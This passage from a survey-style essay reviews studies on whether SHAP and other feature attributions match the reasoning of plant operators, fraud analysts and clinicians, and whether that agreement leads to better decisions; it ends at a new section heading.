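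Most participants also thought the model adjusted the important variables itself, probably because the automatic controls they already use do so. The mining operators couldn't see why the model used the day of the month. Some participants understood the weights but disagreed with the model's choice of sensors, which is the only clear disagreement about reasons in the study. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many disagreed or which sensors they would have chosen.

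*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, the European collaboration behind both papers, concludes that feature importance often rests on correlations, while operators think in causes. It also warns that designers treat the model and its explanation as separate, but operators often don't. When operators call an explanation good or bad, they may therefore be judging the accuracy of recent forecasts rather than the attributions.

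Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations should feature the variables operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations", and argue that this would give operators a basis for assessing predictions. Showing an operator the sensors she considers essential next to a forecast could help her check it. But if the dashboard presents them as the model's reasons, the explanation is unfaithful and her agreement is guaranteed. She could no longer discover that the model ignores a sensor she depends on.

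### Why did the recommended pressure change?

Some plants use software that both forecasts and recommends settings. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) examines one such system, for a machine that crushes ore between two rotating rolls. An optimiser chooses the pressure and roll speed that come closest to meeting two targets, one for tonnes per hour and one for product fineness. Most of its 22 inputs describe the particle sizes in the incoming ore.

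The attributions explain why the recommendation changed between two operating points. The first step is to find how the best setting $p^*$ responds to a small change in an input or target $s$. If $L$ is the penalty for missing the targets, then

$$\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial s} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial p\,\partial s}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the penalty around the best setting. For example, suppose each extra bar of pressure makes the product 3 micrometres finer and the penalty is the squared miss. Then $H$ is 18 and the other factor is 6, so the best pressure falls by a third of a bar for each micrometre of coarseness that the operator allows.

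GradientSHAP, the explainer, averages this sensitivity at a few points between the old situation and the new one, then multiplies the average by the change in the input. In one case (figures altered for confidentiality), the operator asked for 10 tonnes an hour less and a product 10 micrometres coarser, and the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar. GradientSHAP attributed a drop of 3.5 bar to the coarser target and a rise of 0.5 bar to coarser incoming ore.

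Another SHAP method, which reruns the optimiser many times, gave nearly the same scores but took six minutes instead of eight seconds. Their agreement is good evidence that the faster calculation works, but the comparison didn't include an expert's reasons.

A language model, GPT-5, then turned the scores into text. Two process engineers and a specialist in this kind of machine gave informal feedback. The paper's conclusion also mentions plant operators, but the paper lists none among the reviewers. The reviewers found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but they consistently skipped the breakdown of attributions and looked for the recommendation. One reviewer, who had no background in SHAP, wrote that the section on what the SHAP values meant "isn't clear to me".

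Darm and colleagues responded by putting a one-sentence summary first, removing the raw SHAP values, rounding the numbers and giving speeds as percentages of the maximum. These changes probably make the text more useful in a plant. The 2026 survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* makes a similar complaint about attributions. It describes a fatigue monitor that used SHAP to identify chest movement and heart rate as the main signs of fatigue but gave no instruction to act on.

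The experts' approval is harder to interpret, because much of what they approved didn't come from the attributions. The revised text explains that the machine "does not need to crush as hard" when the product can be coarser. SHAP supplied the 3.5 bar figure, but the language model supplied the physical reason, and its prompt included background knowledge about the machine. If SHAP had wrongly credited the whole change to the lower tonnage, the language model could have written that less ore needs less pressure. That might have sounded just as sensible, and nobody tested whether the experts would notice the error.

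The method also applies only when the best settings lie inside the machine's operating limits. If the optimiser would otherwise raise the pressure further but the machine is already at its maximum, an operator would give the limit as the reason. Darm and colleagues leave such cases to future work, although safety may matter most in them.

### Well-written explanations and missed errors

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of this kind improve decisions, using 60 weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity consumption. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations from the SHAP values. Texts produced by similar methods had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study.

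No people took part. The same two language models also made the decisions, standing in for readers without expertise. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and sometimes the written explanation:

| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
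| Estimate the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the third task, only the worked examples came with explanations. The first three differences are small enough to be chance, but the last is not. The researchers produced unreliable forecasts by falsifying the household's past consumption, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm one. The forecast, the SHAP values and the text were all based on these false figures. The text described them as if they made sense, and the language models then accepted 85% of the bad forecasts instead of 70%.

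Another experiment paired some forecasts with an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without text, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% respectively. The rise in confidence with the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests that the presence of text mattered more than its content.

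The lack of improvement on the first task is only weak evidence against the explanations, because the task may have been impossible. Lukassen and colleagues call it forward simulatability, but the language models were shown the forecast and had to estimate its error rather than predict the forecast itself. SHAP values explain how a forecast came about but contain little information about whether it is right. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had errors in the same range, so always choosing that range would have been correct 48% of the time. The language models were correct less often than that, with or without the text.

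The unreliable forecasts are a better test because very low winter consumption is visible in the inputs. The same problem could occur in a plant if a sensor got stuck and an operator received a fluent explanation of why its reading mattered. It is unknown whether operators would be misled as often as a language model, and experiments with human analysts are better evidence on this.

### Events, trends and actions

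In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants showed how they investigate a deviation. They first plot several related variables together and look up to eight hours back for a change that could have caused it. If they find none, they search weeks, months or a year back for a similar situation and see which action worked.

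An operator might explain a forecast by saying, "The temperature dipped at two o'clock, and last time this happened we fixed it by cooking longer." This explanation contains an event, a delay, a past case and an action. An attribution for the same forecast might be 0.45 for recent Kappa values, 0.25 for temperature and less for everything else. To calculate an agreement score, somebody has to reduce the operator's sentence to a list of inputs.

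If the operator's list contains only temperature, the top-1 overlap is 0%, because the model's top input is past Kappa values. But a researcher might leave those values out of the comparison, since no operator would name them as a cause. Temperature then comes first on both lists and the overlap is 100%, although the operator and the model haven't changed. The low score may reflect the difference between a causal explanation and a list of weights.

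Attributions are better suited to some questions than others. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a study at the Boxberg power plant in Germany in which operators used a dashboard for unusual readings. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook reports that they rated feature importance the dashboard's most helpful part because it would guide a colleague in the field to the source of the trouble. Because each sensor has a location, a list of sensors is more useful for showing operators where to look than for explaining why Kappa will rise.

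Combining types of explanation may help operators. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues built a dashboard that showed feature importance beside five similar past situations in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32. The five operators who tried it preferred the combination to either explanation alone, though they struggled to judge how similar the past situations were. Researchers can also translate the attributions, as Decker and colleagues did for bearing frequencies, but there is no formula for turning a pulp mill model's feature weights into the kind of explanation an operator would give.

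A difference in form can also hide a real disagreement. If the temperature dip has already raised Kappa, the model's reliance on Kappa and the operator's explanation, the temperature, may reflect two stages of the same event. To find out whether the model also uses the temperature, one could test it on cases where the temperature has dipped but Kappa hasn't moved yet. If the forecast rises, the model responds to the dip even though Kappa is its top-ranked input. If the forecast stays flat, the model doesn't respond to the dip, and the operator would see the problem coming hours before the forecast rose.

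## Alert and fraud analysts: whether agreement goes with better decisions

The studies so far compared attributions with the reasons of engineers and operators, but none checked whether people who agree with a model's reasons make better decisions. Fraud review is a good place to check because an analyst decides on an order in about a minute and the retailer eventually learns which orders were fraudulent. A plant, by contrast, may wait years for a few dozen pump failures. Most experiments of this kind test only whether attributions help, but two studies also measured how well the attributions matched people's own reasons.

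### Students, alerts and school grades

Weerts and colleagues ran an early study with 159 participants who knew the basics of explainable machine learning but weren't analysts, and the alerts weren't about fraud. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model had been right to flag people as earning over $50,000 a year. They judged each case before and after seeing its SHAP values, and were right 59% of the time before and 61% after. A follow-up test ruled out a difference of more than five points.

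The second experiment measured agreement. Twenty other students looked at cases from a dataset on Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades and indicated whether each input made the predicted outcome more likely, less likely or neither. The researchers compared these answers with the SHAP values, using the signed rank correlation described earlier. The remaining 57 participants then judged alerts from the same dataset, some with SHAP values and some without.

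The analysis estimated how three things changed the log-odds of a correct judgement:

| Effect | Coefficient | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing SHAP values | 0.12 | −0.71 to 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between SHAP values and human intuition | −7.17 | −13.47 to −0.87 | 0.026 |
| Extra effect of seeing SHAP values when agreement is higher | 0.70 | −1.98 to 3.38 | 0.61 |

Weerts and colleagues call none of these significant, although 0.026 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. They used a threshold of 0.005 because they ran several tests. With ten independent tests at 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so ten tests lower it from 0.05 to 0.005.

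The second coefficient is surprisingly negative. Taken at face value, it means that raising agreement by 0.1 roughly halves the odds of a correct judgement, so someone who was right 60% of the time would be right only 42% of the time. But it describes the alerts rather than the effect of reading an explanation, because the estimate includes people who judged the same alerts without SHAP values. One possible reason is that people and the model both predict failure for a pupil with many absences and earlier failures. If that pupil passes, people will have wrongly accepted the alert. The experiment had only about fourteen alerts, so one or two such pupils could have produced the result.

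The third coefficient is the one that matters for explanation alignment, since it measures whether SHAP values help more when they match people's intuition. The odds improve by an estimated 7% for every 0.1 increase in agreement. The interval runs from 18% worse to 40% better, so the experiment was too small to show whether agreement helps.

It did show that attributions can change people's reasons. For one alert, SHAP gave a large score to the pupil's absences. Only 2 of the 20 participants who hadn't seen the SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who had. That supports recording experts' reasons before they see the attributions.

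Students in the first experiment also wrote that they took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was right. This is harmful when the prediction is wrong but its explanation is intuitive. In a think-aloud study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations didn't improve decisions and made people rely more on the model when it was wrong. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found the same pattern with written explanations, and much of the extra reliance was on incorrect predictions.

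### Three fraud analysts, twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional analysts and real orders from an online retailer. The retailer's model, a type of random forest, gives each order a risk score, and analysts review the orders with inconclusive scores. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data and score, and finally the data, score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most important of 111 inputs according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for tree-based models.

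Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new orders. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the orders in the first experiment were fraudulent. They let analysts escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and used 500 orders per condition instead of 200 or 300. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

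They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue called Percent Dollar Regret (PDR). With the values they chose, and setting aside escalated orders, it is

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of blocked legitimate orders} + 3 \times \text{value of approved frauds}}{4 \times \text{value of all legitimate orders}}$$

A legitimate order counts as four times its value because the customer's future business is worth another three times the order. Blocking it costs 0.8 times the order's value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. Approving three fraudulent $100 orders therefore costs $900, while blocking ten legitimate $100 orders costs $800.

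| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per order | 2024: accuracy | 2024: PDR (lower is better) | 2024: seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
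| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| The same with random inputs | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| The same with irrelevant inputs | | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, explanations seem to restore most of the accuracy that analysts lost when they were shown the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't, even at their lenient threshold of 0.1. Two effects did reach that threshold. Analysts decided faster with explanations than with data alone, and they were less accurate with the score than with data alone (p = 0.08).

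The accuracy figures of the two experiments aren't comparable because the share of fraudulent orders differed. Approving every order would have been right 50% of the time in the first experiment and about 85% in the second. The 85% is better than the analysts did in any condition, but approving every order would also have let every fraud through. The first experiment's even mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders may also have put the analysts at a disadvantage, because they were used to most orders being legitimate.

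In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy by almost six points, mainly because analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders. They caught about half of the frauds with or without it, so PDR hardly changed. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure. SHAP explanations slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter explanations by about 14, which adds roughly four hours of work per thousand orders. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with explanations, though this drop could be chance because each condition had only about 75 frauds.

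The sham explanations come closest to a test of agreement, because they cited irrelevant inputs, such as the last two digits of an IP address, that no analyst would give as a reason for blocking an order. Decisions were about equally good with these explanations and with SHAP (PDR was 9.7% for both), presumably because the analysts still had the order data and relied on it. But with the sham explanations, they rated the available information as much worse than with no explanation, and they were less confident than with the real explainers.

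The order of the conditions weakens this comparison. The analysts saw SHAP first and the sham explanations last, so they may have learned to skip explanations by the time they reached the sham ones. The results are also imprecise. The 90% interval for PDR with SHAP was 7.8% to 11.6%, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm of one or two percentage points.

### What the analysts' own scores predicted

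Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, asked the analysts which inputs they considered important. Each analyst filled in a spreadsheet with a row for every input and a column for every reason to suspect or clear an order, such as a suspicious address. For each reason, they scored the inputs from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important). An explainer $E$ then gets the average score of the inputs it shows:

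$$\text{alignment}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[\frac{1}{3 \times 6}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\text{score}_i(x, E_j)\right]$$

Here $x$ runs over the $N$ orders, $i$ over the three analysts and $j$ over the six inputs in the explanation. If an order had several reasons, only the one with the highest score counted. For example, if all three analysts score the six inputs 4, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0, the alignment for that order is 13/6, or about 2.2.

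Unlike top-k overlap, this score doesn't require the analyst's list and the model's to have the same length. However, it ignores whether an input raised or lowered the risk, and it doesn't directly penalize an explainer for leaving out an input that the analysts consider decisive. It also has no chance level, although the average score of all the inputs would have provided one.

Martin and colleagues compared the explainers on simulated analysts, which were random forests trained to detect fraud from the information an analyst might see. In one version, they received only the risk score and the explanation, without the order data:

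| | Alignment, fraud reasons | Alignment, legitimate reasons | PDR, simulated analysts without order data | PDR, real analysts with order data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 2.21 | 1.28 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| SHAP | 2.15 | 1.22 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 2.05 | 1.22 | 15.2% | 11.6% |

For explanations of why an order might be fraudulent, the explainers with higher alignment also gave the simulated analysts lower losses. But the intervals around the alignment scores overlap, and with only three explainers, the two rankings could match by chance. The pattern disappears for explanations of why an order might be legitimate. The analysts explained that all the inputs matter about equally when an order is legitimate.

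LIME's poor result probably has more to do with repetition. Its explanations used only 31 different inputs in total, compared with 89 for SHAP and 104 for TreeInterpreter. A random forest can't learn much from an explanation that hardly changes from order to order, whatever the analysts think of its inputs. Martin and colleagues say that the simulations measure how much predictive information an explanation contains and don't imitate a person's reasoning.

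The differences between explainers weren't significant for the real analysts, so the alignment score didn't predict who would decide better. But an average for each explainer is a crude way to look for such a link. A much more direct test would be to check whether the analysts, who judged about 1,500 orders with real explanations, did better on the orders where the explanation listed inputs they valued. Martin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

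### More confidence, the same accuracy

The three explainers produced different explanations for the same orders. In the 2021 experiment, LIME and TreeInterpreter explanations shared only 23.5% of their inputs on average, so an analyst who agreed fully with one would have disagreed with most of the other. Even two sets of SHAP values for the same prediction can differ, depending on what replaces an unknown input.

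Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight such variants of the Shapley value. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. The cases came from five datasets, two on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. In each review, the participant saw a risk score, either alone or with one variant's attributions, decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence.

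No definition of the Shapley value reliably improved participants' accuracy, but several raised their confidence in their decisions. Averaging unknown inputs over similar cases raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while averaging over all cases raised them by 11%, which could be due to chance.

Extra confidence can do harm even if the first decision stays the same. Suppose a reviewer makes 30 mistakes in 100 decisions and rechecks any decision she is unsure about. If she is unsure about 40% of both her right and wrong decisions, she will recheck 12 of the mistakes. If an explanation reduces that share to 30%, she will recheck only 9. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but they measured confidence and accuracy, not what reviewers did afterwards.

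The audit doesn't rule out a useful effect on accuracy. For the variant that averages over similar cases, the reported error implies that someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time could be right from about 61% to 77% of the time. Only 10% to 38% of participants, depending on the dataset, claimed knowledge of the subject, so most weren't experts. Participants were asked whether the explanations were clear but not for reasons of their own, so the audit can't show whether agreement made them more confident.

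Automated tests didn't predict people's reactions either. The variant with the most concentrated attributions scored best on one common test of faithfulness, yet participants often found it confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such tests to debug explanations, but not in place of user studies.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants also became more confident but not more accurate. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation. But *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deception and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

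### From fraud to pumps

A high agreement score is therefore not yet evidence that a plant's engineers will make safer decisions. To get that evidence, the plant would need to have engineers judge past alarms with known outcomes, both with and without the attributions, and weight their mistakes by cost. If a missed pump failure costs fifty times as much as an unnecessary inspection, unweighted accuracy would be even more misleading than it is for fraud.

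The disappointing results with fraud analysts may not apply in a plant either. A fraud analyst has most of the evidence on her screen, so a list of six inputs mainly repeats what she can already see. But a maintenance engineer can gather more evidence, and an attribution that identifies the right bearing to inspect might save her an hour.

Some experts also write down their reasons as part of the job. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who look for crimes committed by the same offender. Before searching the database, these analysts normally list the behaviours that an offender may repeat. When they used a new AI tool, they often checked the model's predictions against a table of the offender's behaviour that doesn't depend on the model. If engineers recorded their diagnosis and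 reasons before opening the model's output, a plant could compare those reasons with the attributions for every alarm and later see whether decisions were better when the two agreed.

Agreement may still help find a faulty model before anyone installs it. The fraud experiments don't test this, because the analysts worked with a single model that was already in use. *ExSum* (2022) points out that a correct explanation should agree poorly with people's expectations if the model relies on a spurious cue, like the coloured squares in the first section. The analysts' poor ratings of the sham explanations suggest that experts recognise reasons that make no sense. Checking a model once before installation also takes much less time than adding 15 seconds to every decision.

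The check would work less well for a proxy that looks sensible. Suppose a gang in one district placed most of the fraudulent orders in the training data, and the model learned to flag orders with addresses in that district. Analysts expect addresses to matter, so the model would get a high alignment score, but it would miss the gang's orders as soon as the gang moved.

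## Hospital predictions: physicians' rankings and a choice between two models

Hospitals keep detailed records of what happened to their patients, and their specialists can say which signs they would have relied on. Two medical studies used these records and judgments in ways a maintenance team could copy. In the first, physicians rated a model's inputs, and the researchers compared the physicians' ranking with the model's. In the second, clinicians saw attributions from two models and picked the better model without knowing how the two differed.

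### Three paediatricians and a random forest

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, trained models on 8,464 admissions to a hospital in Taiwan. In 1,166 of them, the child went to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The models predicted these cases from up to 41 inputs, such as vital signs, blood tests and existing illnesses. The best model, a random forest, caught 94% of the cases and raised false alarms for 6.5% of the other admissions.

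Three paediatricians, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years' experience, rated the importance of the inputs on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings, sorted the inputs and set the list beside the forest's SHAP ranking:

| | Physicians | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immunodeficiency | Lowest pulse rate |
| 2 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Peak body temperature |
| 3 | Solid tumour | Age |
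| 4 | Respiratory disease | Lowest diastolic blood pressure |
| 5 | Cardiovascular disease | Cardiovascular disease |

The two top-five lists share only cardiovascular disease. The top-ten lists also share neuropsychological disease and the lowest systolic blood pressure, for a total of three inputs. That is barely more than chance would produce, since two random top-ten lists from 41 inputs share 2.4 on average, and 46% of such pairs share at least three. Liu and colleagues still write that the comparison helped them explain the model "without being accused of using a 'black box'".

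The lists also don't show whether high or low values of a factor predict intensive care. The children who went to intensive care had lower peak temperatures than the others (a median of 37.6°C against 38.4°C), but a physician who rated temperature highly might have been thinking of a high fever.

The researchers single out immunodeficiency and solid tumours, which the physicians ranked near the top and the forest ranked near the bottom. They suggest that doctors' proactive care keeps such children out of intensive care. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) retells a similar, classic case in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death because hospitals treated them faster and more aggressively. Such a model's predictions match the records, but a hospital that treated these patients less because of their low predicted risk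 would endanger them.

Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and rarity could produce the same gap. Few children may have these conditions, which would then rank low even if they were decisive for the children who have them, like the metal particles in the first section. A physician who rates immunodeficiency presumably imagines a child who has it. Looking at the attributions only for children with immunodeficiency could separate the two explanations. If the condition raises their predicted risk a lot, its low ranking comes from rarity. Neither explanation obviously covers oxygen saturation, which the physicians ranked second but which was not in the forest's top ten, although American guidelines recommend intensive care for children with low oxygen.

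Another complication is that the forest mostly predicts a decision made by doctors, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between the reasons doctors give and the reasons they act on.

The physicians' list is also less precise than it looks. The average of three ratings on a five-point scale can take only 13 values, so 41 inputs must produce many ties. If one physician changes a rating by one point, the input's average moves by a third of a point, and the input may pass several others in the ranking. An average of 4 can mean that all three physicians chose 4, or that two chose 5 and one chose 2, and Liu and colleagues don't report how closely the three agreed. The list can help readers find good questions, such as why the forest gives so little weight to immunodeficiency. The researchers warn readers to combine the model with clinical judgement for children with this condition. The list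 can't show that paediatricians in general would weight the inputs as the model does, and it contains nothing about the reasons for any particular child's prediction.

In *Temporal Fusion Nexus*, Kumar, Rauch and colleagues (2026) had a single clinician with over 20 years' experience rate the inputs of a kidney-transplant model. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the model's SHAP values was 0.62 for loss of the transplant, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death. With 26 inputs, 0.62 is well above chance. But the model also uses doctors' notes, and a version with only the notes was about as accurate in most tests. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts of the text mattered, so the correlations may leave out much of what the model used.

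### The same top input for different reasons

Gennatas and colleagues asked clinicians about combinations of inputs. They turned the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients into 126 rules for predicting death, each defining a group of patients by a few inputs. A rule might cover patients over 75 with low blood pressure and a low score for consciousness. Fifteen clinicians judged how each group's risk compared with the average, without seeing how many had died. The clinicians took 41 minutes on average. Such a rule could also express the engineer's worry about vibration and heat rising together, which a ranking of single inputs can't.

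The researchers compared the clinicians' answers with actual death rates and investigated the largest gaps. In one, patients with the lowest consciousness score died less often than the clinicians expected. They found that every patient on a breathing tube had this score in the database, because staff couldn't assess their responses.

Another gap involved a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. It was the most important input both for a random forest that predicted deaths and for the clinicians' answers, so a comparison of rankings would have shown that they agreed on the top input. However, the clinicians were thinking about the lungs, while the forest used the measure as a proxy for whether the patient had a breathing tube. The measure was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of them without a tube, and the researchers had replaced the missing values with the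 average. Among patients with values just above that average or higher, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The clinicians' low estimate of the risk was about right for the patients without a tube.

### Making a model respect a clinical expectation

Researchers can also build experts' knowledge into a model during training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, for a model that predicts whether a man will be alive ten years after prostate cancer treatment. Their data covered 85,432 patients and 23 inputs.

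Clinicians expect that a more advanced cancer never improves a patient's chance of survival if everything else stays the same. The researchers checked whether the model's predictions followed this pattern by setting one input to each of its possible values for all test patients and averaging the predictions at each value. As they raised the tumour stage, the average predicted survival rose at some points and fell at others. The same happened with PSA, a blood protein used as a marker for prostate cancer, and with one of the two grades for how abnormal the cancer cells look. The model was trained on data from more than 68,000 patients, so a small sample does not explain these results.

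To decide which inputs to constrain, Vallon and colleagues sent a survey to five clinicians. It asked how an increase in each input would affect survival with the others held fixed. The researchers took the inputs on which a majority agreed and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine that should only ever lower the prediction: age, other illnesses, PSA, four measures of stage and both cell grades. For each of these, the model $f$ had to satisfy

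$$f(\ldots, x, \ldots) \geq f(\ldots, x', \ldots) \quad \text{whenever } x \leq x'$$

with all other inputs equal. The software's documentation, XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, shows that this takes one extra setting. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, and with the constraint on, it rules out splits that would break the required order.

The constraints did not measurably reduce accuracy. With or without them, the model had a 77% chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who had died. The constrained model did better with only 100 or 200 training patients, and the two were equal with more. Reversing all nine constraints made the model significantly worse at every training size, so not every set of constraints would have been harmless.

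A constraint of this kind controls only the direction of an effect. A model could satisfy it while ignoring tumour stage completely, which no clinician would do. Some inputs also have no single right direction. More vibration rarely means a healthier bearing, but a pump can wear faster when its flow is either far below or far above the design value. Forcing the predicted risk to rise with flow would make the model wrong at low flows.

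The benefit of expert knowledge may appear only when conditions change. Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most. This lowered accuracy on patients from the same database, but raised it after the database's owners had recoded the inputs and on patients from later years. But when they removed more rules, keeping only the 53 with the closest agreement, accuracy on the new data fell again. Vallon and colleagues tested their models on patients from the same two years as the training data, so they could have missed a similar benefit.

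### Thirty-six patients each

The constrained and unconstrained models were about equally accurate but gave different attributions. Vallon and colleagues measured the difference for each patient by adding up the gaps between the two sets of SHAP values:

$$d = \sum_j \left|\phi_j^{A} - \phi_j^{B}\right|$$

They then tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model. They used nine pairs of models trained on 400 patients, chosen from the pairs whose attributions differed most. Six clinicians judged 36 patients each, or 216 in all. For each patient, the clinician saw two bar charts in random order, one from each model, showing the five most important inputs and their effects on the prediction. The clinician then picked the chart that showed the better prediction. The clinicians had watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions to check that they understood the charts.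 They knew the study was about aligning models with clinical experience, but nobody told them how the two models differed.

The physicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with choosing at random. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the distance between the charts was greater. Each extra unit of distance in the analysis multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.34 (p = 0.031), which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. Vallon and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tell the models apart more easily when the attributions differ more.

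The overall figure of 47.7% makes this hard to accept. If clinicians guessed when the charts looked alike and recognised the better model when the charts differed, they should have chosen the constrained model more than half the time overall. A rising trend around that average implies that they preferred the unconstrained model when the charts were similar, and there is no obvious reason for that. Chance could have hidden a small overall preference for the constrained model, but it could also have produced the trend. The analysis allowed for differences between the nine pairs of models but not between the six clinicians, which may make the p-value too small.

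The charts may also have been the wrong tool. The unconstrained model's fault is in how its prediction changes as PSA rises, but each chart shows one patient with one PSA value. A clinician can see that a PSA of 8 lowered the prediction, but not that a PSA of 10 would have raised it. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts might not fully capture the difference between the models. In an earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people were good at choosing the better of two text classifiers by comparing their explanations, although test accuracy favoured the other one. The researchers had removed many words that wouldn't generalise from the better classifier's training data. Their task differed because a meaningless word is easy to spot in a single explanation, unlike a curve that bends the wrong way.

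### What a blind choice records

Asking clinicians to choose between two models does remove one source of inflated results. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions. They had no second model to compare, so they might have rated a worse one just as highly, as engineers might when they review explanations after the fact. In a blind comparison, a clinician who likes bar charts or wants to please the researchers has no reason to favour either model. The constrained model could therefore lose, and a clear win would have been much better evidence than a high rating.

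But the result is a preference between two charts, which may have little to do with the clinician's own reasons. She might pick the left chart because she agrees with its first input, or because the right one contains something absurd. She might also think both are wrong. Preferences can also depend on presentation. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 comparisons of AI answers to clinical questions. Length, clarity and completeness accounted for 51.7% of the part of clinicians' preferences that it could explain, and accuracy and harmlessness accounted for the other 48.3%.

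Only one clinician saw each patient in the prostate study, so we can't tell whether the six were guessing or disagreeing. The total would be close to 50% if they were guessing, but also if three reliably preferred the constrained model and three reliably preferred the other. In *MedSonor* (2026), which compared medical language models, six physicians made 120 comparisons each, including 18 that were the same for everyone. On those 18, physicians agreed with each other only 53% to 60% of the time, and all six made the same choice in four.

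A maintenance team could repeat the blind choice using past alarms, giving some of the same alarms to every engineer. It could also allow ties, so that engineers with no preference don't have to pick a model. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) allowed ties when four clinicians compared the same 50 pairs of explanations. If, before seeing the charts, each engineer also wrote down the signs she relied on, the team could check whether she preferred the model that relied on the same signs.

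## When the more accurate model agrees less with experts

If the more accurate of two models relies less on the signs that a maintenance team's engineers trust, the team may have to choose between accuracy and agreement with its engineers. The right choice depends on why the more accurate model agrees less with them.

### Accuracy and agreement across many models

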